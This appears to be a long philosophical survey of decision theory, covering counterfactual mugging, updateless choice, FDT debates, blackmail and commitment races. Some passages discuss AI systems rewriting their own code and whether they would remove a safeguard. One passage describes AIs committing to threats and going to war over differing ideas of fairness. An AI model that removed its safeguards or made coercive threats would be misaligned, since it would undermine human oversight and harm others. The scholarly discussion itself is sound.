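| Monday, before the rewrite | Refuses | May pay |

The rewrite can't have caused Monday's forecast, so Son of CDT keeps its money. But the rewrite may still be evidence about that forecast, because if a machine was going to rewrite itself this way on Tuesday, Omega probably expected it to pay. That gives Son of EDT a reason to pay.

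It seems arbitrary for a machine to treat two otherwise identical requests differently because of a date, and someone who thinks paying Omega is rational will think Son of CDT fixes only part of the problem. But the CDT agent that made the change would not regret it, since it expected to profit from every commitment it took on. The approach is attractive because it gives even an agent that rejects updateless choice a reason to pay in some cases. However, it can't justify setting aside anything the agent knew when it made the change. If Omega had already told the machine on Monday that the coin had landed tails, neither kind of successor would have a reason to pay. The same applies to digits of pi, where the successor can use only the mathematical uncertainty it had on Tuesday.

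### Agents that would leave their own rule alone

An updateless agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should have no need to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove this in *Understanding Trust*. They regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, as CDT does in Newcomb's problem. They also have a practical motive, since a safeguard in an AI system is of little use if the system would want to remove it.

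One theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that compares whole policies. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, another policy behaves identically from the outside but leaves the code alone. For example, a robot that would alter its own circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to, and then act as the altered robot would have acted. The two policies are equally good, so a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

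Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an unfair world could reward agents simply for changing their code. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent to a rewrite that doesn't change its behaviour.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation. A realistic agent has to think again in each new situation, so its earlier self must trust later decisions that it can't yet predict. Such an agent is closer to UDT1, Dai's original version, which chooses a response to one observation at a time.

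A UDT1 agent can have good reason to rewrite itself as a UDT1.1 agent, though. It can get stuck with a poor combination of responses that it can't improve by changing one response at a time, like the two copies that settle for $6 each when they could have had $10.

The next theorem therefore rules out such traps by assuming that any policy at least as good overall as the agent's own also looks at least as good one act at a time. Under this condition, a UDT1 agent in a fair world never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But Demski and colleagues admit that the condition comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, when the aim was to explain how the agent could know that.

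In their most ambitious theorem, the agent knows only that its later acts will follow the UDT1 rule, not which acts they will be. Their proof that the agent won't want to rewrite itself needs several restrictions. Each rewrite can change the response to only one observation and can't trigger further rewrites. The agent must also expect at least as much value from its later choice as it would if it could already work out the best one. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches, which assume agents with unlimited computing power.

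The theorems also use the agent's own prior to evaluate every rewrite, so an agent with a terrible prior can be as satisfied with its rule as an agent with a good prior. A policy that responds to evidence protects an agent from a poor prior, but whether the best policy responds to evidence can depend on the predictor. In one example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails to agents that would have paid after heads.

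If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses the agent actually saw, the best policy is to pay when the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. But Omega might set the chance of the reward equal to the overall probability that the agent would pay, across every series of practice tosses it could have seen. Refusing after ten heads would then reduce the chance of a reward in every case where the final toss lands tails, and the best policy is to pay regardless of the practice tosses.

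## Whether to follow the policy when no commitment was ever made

In the original counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of Omega's wager after the coin has landed tails. It has promised nothing, made no plan and had no chance to rewrite itself, so it can't justify paying by pointing to a commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers why such an agent might still pay. The agent might care about what happens in possibilities that didn't come about, it might be Omega's simulation, or it might find that the rival theories have worse faults. The fourth motivation, rewriting oneself in advance, no longer applies once the agent has lost the toss. Many defenders of paying start from a simpler argument, that agents who pay end up richer.

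### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis explains that one-boxers see Newcomb's problem as a choice between a million dollars and a thousand. Two-boxers like Lewis think they have no choice about whether to get the million, because it is already either there or not.

The same taunt seems to work against agents that refuse to pay Omega. Suppose Omega plays with 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and half the coins in each group land heads:

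| | 500 agents who see heads | 500 agents who see tails | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | $10,000 each | −$100 each | $4,950 |
| Refusers | $0 each | $0 each | $0 |

The two sides accept the same figures but disagree about which group of agents to count. Averaged over heads and tails, payers are richer than refusers by $4,950. Among the agents Omega asks for money, all of whom have seen tails, refusers are richer by $100.

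Newcomb's problem raises the same question. If the predictor is reliable but not perfect, the richer agents are:

| Agents compared | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters the problem | One-boxers | One-boxers | Payers |
| Everyone who knows the same things when choosing | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Refusers, by $100 |
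| Everyone with the same box contents or the same toss | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Refusers, by $100 |

In these cases, counting everyone who enters the problem favours updateless choice, counting those who know the same things favours EDT, and counting those in the same circumstances favours CDT. We can't use the argument to show which theory is right unless we already know whom to count.

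In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica taunts a two-boxer named Chloe for ending up with less money. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her, then reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. EDT agents take both boxes in that game and usually leave with less than one-boxers do. Anyone who uses the taunt to support EDT therefore has to explain why it doesn't also count against EDT.

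Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz concludes that such comparisons matter only if everyone faces the same choice.

A defender of paying can answer that the host rewards people for their opinions, while Omega rewards agents for what they would do, so a CDT agent that would pay for some unrelated reason also gets the $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does best only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and hypothetical behaviour in that problem. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that a defender of CDT will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because what people get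 also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which they can't control.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) also finds it unclear what "gets the most utility" means. Demski commented that the phrase has a definite meaning for updateless decision theory, which gets the highest expected value as judged by its own prior. MacAskill thinks this is a poor standard. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that, judged by the prior, this person should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich the person turns out to prefer, which is hummus.

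Demski is right about the sandwiches, and the definition makes the claim precise. But the definition also makes the prior the standard of success, and an agent that has seen tails can ask why it should accept that standard. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can envy one-boxers who knew exactly what she knew, but someone who refuses to pay after seeing tails has nobody with the same information to envy. Defenders of updateless choice often say that rational agents should win, but after tails, refusing also looks like winning because it leaves the agent $100 better off than paying.

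The argument from average riches doesn't depend on any earlier commitment, so if it works at all, it applies to an agent born into the problem. It is weaker when Omega uses the parity of a digit of pi. If that digit is even, Omega asks every agent to pay and rewards none of them, so payers end up poorer than refusers however many agents play. Payers end up richer only if we average over many different digits, about half of them odd, or over games in which Omega might have bet the other way.

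### Caring about the other result

An EDT agent that cares about worlds where the coin landed heads can have a reason to pay even if it was born into the problem. According to *Disentangling four motivations*, it must think it likely enough that there is a world where it was born into the other branch. If it cares about money there as much as money here, a credence of about 1% is enough, since 1% of $10,000 is $100.

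But an agent need not care about such worlds, and even Demski, a prominent defender of updateless choice, accepts this. In *Coherent Care*, he argues that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose and not work against each other, but he thinks an agent may still refuse to pay Omega because "it wants its utility in the real world, not some other one". On this view, the agent is unsure what it ought to value, and learning how the coin landed settles part of that question.

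Demski considers testing whether an agent's decisions conflict by checking whether some other policy would be better from every point of view the agent might come to hold. In the mugging, a policy of paying is better for the agent after heads and a policy of refusing is better after tails, so both pass the test. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying is better than never paying however the coin lands, so never paying fails, even for an agent that cares only about the actual world. Demski says this account is not completely worked out, but it shows how someone could pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in the mugging.

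This reason doesn't easily extend to a digit of pi, because it would require caring about impossible worlds, which *Disentangling four motivations* describes as nonsensical. A commenter on the post suggests an indirect reason. The agent that knows the digit has reason to cooperate with a version of itself that hasn't calculated it, and that version has reason to take seriously the possibility that the digit is odd. This might persuade an agent that once didn't know the digit, but it is harder to see why an agent that has always known it should let such a version of itself influence its choice.

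### Being the simulation

An agent that thinks it might be Omega's simulation can pay for ordinary causal reasons, even if it follows CDT and was born into the problem. A probability of about 1% is enough to justify paying if it would want the real agent to have the money.

It does require changing the story, though, because Omega isn't perfectly honest if it tells its simulation that the coin landed tails when the coin really landed heads. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, also points out that if Omega stipulated that its simulations are not conscious, an agent aware of its own consciousness would know it was not a simulation. One could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious mind must itself be conscious, but that claim is controversial, and a decision theory shouldn't have to rely on it.

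Bentham's Bulldog adds that a self-interested simulation would care about itself, not about the bank balance of somebody outside the simulation. *Disentangling four motivations* describes a related problem. Omega could predict an agent that wants paperclips by simulating one that reasons the same way but wants staplers, and neither would want to help the other. The post considers this mainly a problem for CDT agents. It also notes that Omega might save effort by using a rough model, which may not choose as the full agent would.

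A defender of FDT who posts as dxu tries to get a similar result without a literal simulation. In dxu's view, someone facing one of these problems could be real or merely hypothetical, depending on what they decide. Schwarz replies in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. This seems right if the agent's evidence that it exists is as good as ours.

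It is unclear whether the simulation argument still applies when a digit of pi replaces the coin. Nobody can simulate a world in which an even digit is odd, but Omega could trick a simulated agent into miscalculating the digit. An agent that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to pay. In both versions, though, the agent pays because it is unsure which situation it is in. The puzzle is about an agent that is certain it is real and that the coin landed tails, and the argument gives that agent no reason to pay.

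### Only the situation one is in

The usual argument against following the policy is that a choice should depend on how the options compare in the situation one is really in. Ralph Wedgwood (2013) develops this idea in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, drawing on a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings*. When Frodo wishes that the present troubles had not come in his lifetime, Gandalf answers that we can decide only what to do with the time we have.

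Wedgwood takes the "time" to be all the facts one cannot affect, which decision theorists call a state of nature. One state may be much nicer than another, but that is no reason to choose one act over another, because no act can bring about the nicer state. Bassett (2015) states this principle in *A critique of benchmark theory* as the claim that we should judge an action in a given state only against the other actions available in that state.

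In Newcomb's problem, Wedgwood compares each option's payoff with the midpoint of the two options' payoffs in the same state. Taking both boxes scores +$500 whether or not the million is there, and taking one box scores −$500. His rule doesn't allow comparing the one-boxer's million with the two-boxer's thousand, because those payoffs belong to different states. In the mugging, the agent knows that the coin landed tails, and in that state refusing is better by $100.

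Wedgwood's principle rules out paying after tails, and it can also rule out adopting a policy of paying before the toss. Suppose Omega made its forecast last week but hasn't yet tossed the coin. The forecast is now part of the state of nature. Whatever it was, a policy of refusing saves $100 if the coin lands tails and makes no difference if it lands heads, so by the principle the agent should adopt that policy. Someone who wants to pay therefore has to reject the principle's treatment of past predictions as well as set aside the result of the toss.

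Wedgwood's principle can also be expensive. In one of his examples, you must choose between two boxes after a reliable predictor has filled them:

| Prediction | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| You will choose Left | $100 | $120 |
| You will choose Right | $1,000 | $500 |

Wedgwood recommends Left. If you choose Left, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so you miss only the extra $20 in Right. If you choose Right, you probably miss an extra $500 in Left. But people who choose Left nearly always leave with $100, and those who choose Right nearly always leave with $500. He reports that many of the philosophers he consulted disagreed with him.

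He also found it hard to turn the principle into a complete theory. With more than two options, the natural benchmark is the average value of everything one could do. But people can always do terrible things, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise, and including enough of these in the average can reverse the recommendation from Left to Right. One can still accept the principle without this benchmark, as CDT agents in effect do.

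The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a more serious challenge. However the coin lands, an agent following the principle keeps its $100 and so ends up poorer than an agent that always pays. A defender of the principle can reply, correctly, that the agent never had a chance to make both choices at once. But this reply is less satisfying here than in the mugging, where an agent that refuses after tails ends up richer than one that pays.

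### The Bomb

MacAskill defends a narrower principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what situation you are in and what every option will give you, you should take the one with the best payoff. He illustrates it with a case called Bomb.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left, you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to forecast your choice. She put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and her chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

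CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT requires you to take Left, despite the bomb. If your decision procedure output "Left", the predictor's simulation would almost certainly have done the same, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. From the earlier standpoint, a policy of taking Left has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of burning you to death, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy if you consider burning to death less bad than losing $10²⁶.

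Demski accepts the recommendation to take Left. He compares MacAskill to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then says the bet was irrational. In his view, anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. Almost everyone who would take Left finds it empty and keeps the $100.

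The analogy is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas you can still take Right. Demski's argument shows that it was a good idea to be someone who takes Left. Whether you should take Left now is the same question as whether to pay in the mugging, but with a painful death in place of a $100 loss. Someone who pays Omega has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, so they can't use it to justify taking Right. They would have to say that the stakes make a difference, or that they would never have accepted even a tiny risk of burning to death to save $100.

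Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. An updateless agent that sees a bomb therefore takes Right and survives.

If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Dai imagines someone who cares only about whichever of the two they are. If they are the simulation, they will cease to exist as soon as they choose, so their choice doesn't matter to them. If they are the real person, taking Left will kill them. So they should take Right. Dai says updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and not to being a particular person in them.

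Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would have wanted, before opening their eyes, to bind themselves to taking Left. Dai agreed, but thought the person could answer that they had not done so, and that Right was now the rational choice. He did not know how to rebut this without showing that such selfish values are somehow wrong. That is a substantial concession about human beings, though he thought the difficulty might matter less for AI systems, which could be built without such values.

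Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which you already have the policy's benefit by the time you must follow it. While everyone in the world is asleep, a predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would cut off your own leg for no further benefit. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would, and it is right 99.9% of the time. A policy of cutting off your leg raises your chance of waking from 0.1% to 99.9%, so FDT recommends it, even though you will have been awake for thirty years when you do it.

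This case is much like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that you lose more by following the policy. Bomb is closer to counterfactual mugging, because the policy has brought you nothing. If you follow the policy only when it has already benefited you, you need a reason other than that it was best from the earlier standpoint.

### Whether the rival theories are worse

A defender of updateless choice can admit that Bomb is uncomfortable and argue that the alternatives are worse. *Disentangling four motivations* describes how someone might reach this view. They reject CDT because it recommends two-boxing, and EDT because it seems to recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They then adopt updateless decision theory directly, because even improved versions of CDT and EDT recommend against paying when an agent is born into a mugging that uses a digit of pi.

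Only this reason could cover both agents born into the problem and problems that depend on mathematical facts, provided the prior treats those facts as uncertain. But it relies on the judgement that refusing to pay is a fault. As the post observes, an agent that knows the rewarding world is impossible can just as naturally say that it wins by not paying.

The post puts more weight on a different fault. Without updateless choice, agents need probabilities for where they are and which copy they might be, and some ways of combining these with a decision theory lead to guaranteed losses, as with Sleeping Beauty's bets. A commenter replies that nobody can avoid such questions, because forming beliefs about the world requires deciding how likely one was to exist and observe it. An updateless agent can choose without answering them, but it still has to answer them if it wants to know what is true.

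The argument also requires that updateless theories not have equally bad faults. MacAskill argues that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing, the result that motivated it. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A predictor could then do better than chance just by knowing where people come from, without running anything like their decision procedure. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

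Demski suggests that a defender of FDT could accept two-boxing here, since the theory does not require one-boxing against every kind of predictor. Your choice might also be partly connected to the prediction. If 10% of Scots, including you, read a fairy tale as children that affects how they choose, then supposing that you choose differently might mean supposing that the other readers do too. This change could be too small to affect the prediction.

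MacAskill also doubts there is a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before a number whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two machines compute the same thing if the sign means the opposite there, but different things if it means what it means to us. So whether FDT tells you to cooperate with a similar machine could depend on how someone interprets its symbols. Demski replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs a fact of this kind anyway. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post proposes using David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation.

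MacAskill also imagines gradually turning a mindless physical cause into a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing, which he finds implausible. Demski thinks this argument proves too much, because it would also count against CDT, whose recommendation can reverse when a small shift in probability changes which causal story is more likely. This is a good reply to the complaint about sudden jumps, but it doesn't settle where the line between a cause and a predictor lies.

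Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. In his case Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent in his place doesn't have one, and lives a better life.

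Some readers replied that the case is incoherent, because the father could have faced the same choice only if his existence had depended on his own father's choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answers that the man only needs reason to believe his father faced it. Another reader objected that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent has better options than the FDT agent. Chloe's complaint about Newcomb's problem is very similar. A defender of FDT can try to distinguish the cases by saying that Newcomb's predictor offers everyone the same terms, but then the argument again depends on what counts as fair.

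Schwarz also thinks there is an easier way to build agents that cooperate. If each player in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about their own, both will stay silent if they follow CDT. So to build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, he would give a CDT agent concern for others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

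A reader complained that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. The reader proposed treating thought experiments like software tests, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards FDT fails every test in his post. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer if we assume the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice depend on the same decision procedure. A CDT agent can grant that assumption and still point out that the boxes are already full or empty. Neither side has found a case that the other considers a clear defeat, and Schwarz admits that he can't prove his judgements from neutral premises.

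### Giving less weight to what didn't happen

An agent can give unrealised possibilities a weight *w* between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (counting them as much as the actual world). With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, the agent pays after tails if *w* times the reward is greater than the price.

| Reward after heads | Price after tails | Pays if *w* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.01 |
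| $1,000 | $100 | 0.1 |
| $200 | $100 | 0.5 |
| $101 | $100 | About 0.99 |

A fully updateless agent accepts even the last deal, which is worth only 50 cents before the toss. An agent that gives other possibilities half weight accepts the original deal and rejects the last one, which is probably how many people would like to respond. In the pi version, this agent could give impossible worlds a smaller weight or none. Because the weight is part of the agent's present values, it doesn't matter whether the agent was born into the problem.

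There are several ways to defend such a weight. It might measure how much the agent cares about people in worlds that didn't come about. It might apply only to selfish aims, so that the agent's concern for itself narrows to the self it turns out to be, while its concern for others stays the same. Or it might measure the agent's confidence in the argument for updateless choice. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the lost $10,000 should count fully could value it at $200 and pay the $100. That may be sensible for someone who has to answer Omega today, but it leaves open whether the argument is correct.

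Partial weighting reduces but does not remove the conflict between earlier and later selves. Suppose the reward is $150 and the price is $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $25. After tails, an agent with a weight of one half values the reward at $75 and refuses to pay. If it knew about the game in advance, it would pay up to $25 to bind itself to paying, and over many such games it would do worse than an agent that always paid. Someone who rejects updated choice because it leads agents to abandon good plans will object to any weight below 1 for much the same reason.

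### A theory of commitment

Another way to reconcile the two sides is to say they answer different questions. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to judge acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting could then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied (2026) invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. On his proposal, decision theory covers which choices are rational, and commitment theory covers which future choices to bind ourselves to, including ones that will no longer be rational when the time comes. A person who takes the bomb is then keeping faith with their past self and has been unlucky. They needn't believe that taking it is rational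 or that they are changing the past.

This makes the behaviour easier to understand. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before, without reconsidering whether it is worth it. But a commenter on the post suggests another ending for the person facing the bomb. The predictor almost never errs, so seeing a bomb is strong evidence that the person's commitment was never firm enough to make them take the box with the bomb. In this ending, the person concludes that they were unworthy and takes the other box.

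Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so easily. He would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational than accept that they should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, one about decisions and one about commitments. He offers the commitment reading as a starting point for discussion and doesn't think it is the whole truth. On his Substack, a reader compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, since the best procedure for choosing need not produce the best act each time. Schmied disagreed, because he thinks the seemingly irrational act really is correct. He thinks defending that claim requires metaphysics, which he takes up in later posts of a series called *Decision theory and metaphysics*.

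Demski rejects the division for another reason. In *Coherent Care*, he argues that an agent's decisions belong together, like the parts of an animal, because they serve common purposes. Good advice therefore shouldn't treat them as separate moments or set them against each other. He thinks that using one decision theory for acts and another for policies overlooks this. The argument is strongest when all of an agent's later selves want the same thing, and weaker in the mugging, where Demski allows that an agent may care only about how the coin actually landed.

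The commitment reading has the same limits as rewriting oneself. Someone who made the great commitment years ago has a reason to pay Omega, even if the bet was on a digit of pi, as long as they had not calculated that digit when they committed. But someone who never made the commitment has no past self to be loyal to in this way, and making it after seeing tails would only cost them $100. They could still commit to paying in all future games and refuse in this one.

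## Threats, early commitments and possibilities the earlier self had not thought of

Someone who can predict an agent can use the prediction to hand out rewards, as Omega does, or to decide whether the agent is worth threatening. Carrying out a threat usually harms the person who makes it, so a threat makes sense mainly against someone who is likely to give in.

### Refusing blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market, and an honest researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. Barnett simplifies the figures to damages of $150 and a payment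 of $100.

Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent $100 and refusing costs $150. A CDT agent therefore pays, and the researcher, who can foresee this, releases the virus. A policy of refusing removes the researcher's motive:

| Agent's policy | What the researcher does | Agent's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | Releases the virus | −$100 | +$100 |
| Refuse if threatened | Does nothing | $0 | $0 |

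The forecast doesn't have to be perfect for refusing to be the better policy. If the researcher judges agents correctly with probability *q*, an agent that pays can expect to lose 100*q* dollars and one that refuses 150(1 − *q*), so refusing is better when *q* is greater than 0.6. But refusing gains nothing against someone who releases the virus whatever the agent would do, because payers then lose $100 and refusers lose $150.

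One objection to refusing blackmail is that the agent ignores the fact that someone has already threatened it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this using Fiona, an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter that demands $1,000. She compares a world where she pays with one where she refuses and so never received the letter. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never has to act on this strange comparison, because nobody blackmails her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even while holding the letter, Fiona wouldn't want to switch to CDT for a moment, since by her reasoning agents who switch attract more blackmail. This shows that FDT agents approve of their own rule, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that holding the letter settles whether she received it.

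EDT agents can be tricked in another way. In a second case from Soares and Fallenstein, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the trading system $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message, which explains all this, only if either the scandal is coming or the system would pay, but not both.

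An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that it will lose $100 million with no scandal if it pays, and $150 million with a scandal if it refuses. It therefore pays, although paying does not prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and a policy of refusing has one of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million, so an EDT agent that chose its policy then would refuse.

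### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein then make the first case harder. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code when the agent gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. The researcher decides afterwards whether to release the virus, having worked out from the old code whether the agent would install the patch.

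Barnett, like Soares and Fallenstein, thinks an ordinary CDT agent will turn the patch down. Nothing it does now can affect the old code, so it treats the probability *p* of an attack as fixed. It expects to lose 150*p* dollars with the patch but only 100*p* without it, because it would then pay. An agent that was certain of an attack would give up almost $50 to avoid the patch. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

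Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent that chooses among whole policies refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because its choice has no causal effect on the earlier copy of its program that the researcher is examining. They conclude that an agent must consider logical connections as well as causal ones. The copy is the same program as the agent, so it will make the same decision about the patch.

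Barnett replies that causal effects are enough, because the original code is the agent's policy and a policy of refusing leads the researcher to expect a refusal. Barnett finds it incoherent to accept that the original code reflects the agent's decision but deny that the code is the policy the agent is choosing.

The dispute is therefore about when the policy came into existence. Soares and Fallenstein are right if it began with the program that is running now, and Barnett is right if it began with the code that the researcher copied. But Barnett's answer would not cover every blackmailer. Suppose the researcher had never seen the code and had based the forecast on a study of the programmer, finished before the programmer wrote any code. The agent's policy does not cause that forecast, so Barnett's agent would treat the threat as fixed and pay.

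### Chicken against a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if they crash. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider a driver, Alice, whose opponent predicts how she would respond and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves, −1 if her opponent dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare.

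Under updated choice, Alice swerves if she sees the predictor dare, since she would rather lose 1 than 10. The predictor expects this and dares. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor does better by swerving, and she gets 0. Like an agent that refuses blackmail, she benefits from being ready to take a loss that she never has to take.

That changes if some opponents are stubborn and dare regardless of Alice's policy. Let *p* be the prior probability that she faces one. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a stubborn opponent, for an expected value of −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver dares, both kinds of opponent dare and she gets −1. Always daring is the worse policy once *p* exceeds 1/10.

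| Probability of a stubborn opponent | Always dare | Swerve if the opponent dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1 | Dare |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | Swerve |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

Suppose *p* is 5%, so Alice's best policy is to dare. In one game out of twenty, the other driver dares anyway. Alice then knows that he is stubborn, because a normal predictor would have swerved, and that swerving would save her 9. If she chooses updatelessly, she still dares and crashes. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to take the box with the bomb will also think it is irrational to crash here.

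Macé and colleagues call a predictor "crazy" if he dares regardless of Alice's policy, even if he does so because he wrongly predicted that she would swerve. They think similar cases are more likely in bargaining, where the other side may have committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered.

### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers two sides that can both commit themselves, and that choose purely by expected consequences without caring how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then does better to swerve than to crash.

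An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning about its rival's commitment, even if the rival committed at an earlier time. Adopting updateless choice is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to adopt it early. But the earlier they adopt it, the less they know about the situations they are committing themselves to.

If both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash. Agents that only want to resist bullying can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have committed to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

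Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $33.33 and the second $66.67. If the first insists on at least $50 and the second on at least $66.67, their demands add up to $116.67. In Kokotajlo's story, each regards the other as a bully and they end up at war.

One could object that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would be better off as a group if they all thought for longer, but each gains by committing before the others do, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that people seldom make or carry out such threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI could do so by changing its code. He adds that people do make brutal threats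 where there is no government to stop them. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it.

These replies show only that a race is possible, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that it is a big problem. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent commit itself before simulating its rival, to avoid the rival's influence. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

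### Strategic ignorance and learning

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that these races come from a trade-off no agent can avoid. Acting on a piece of information lets an agent respond to it well, but others may exploit that dependence. The agent can prevent this by not acting on the information, but then it loses the benefit of learning. For example, Alice can watch for stubborn opponents and swerve when she meets one, in which case normal opponents will bully her, or she can always dare and sometimes crash.

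The earlier self makes this choice using only its prior. If the prior wrongly makes responding to what other agents do look dangerous, the agent may never act on the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Two updateless agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, as the two bargainers did.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. In his view, information could harm such an agent only if someone set out to punish it for knowing something, and nobody should be able to profit from that.

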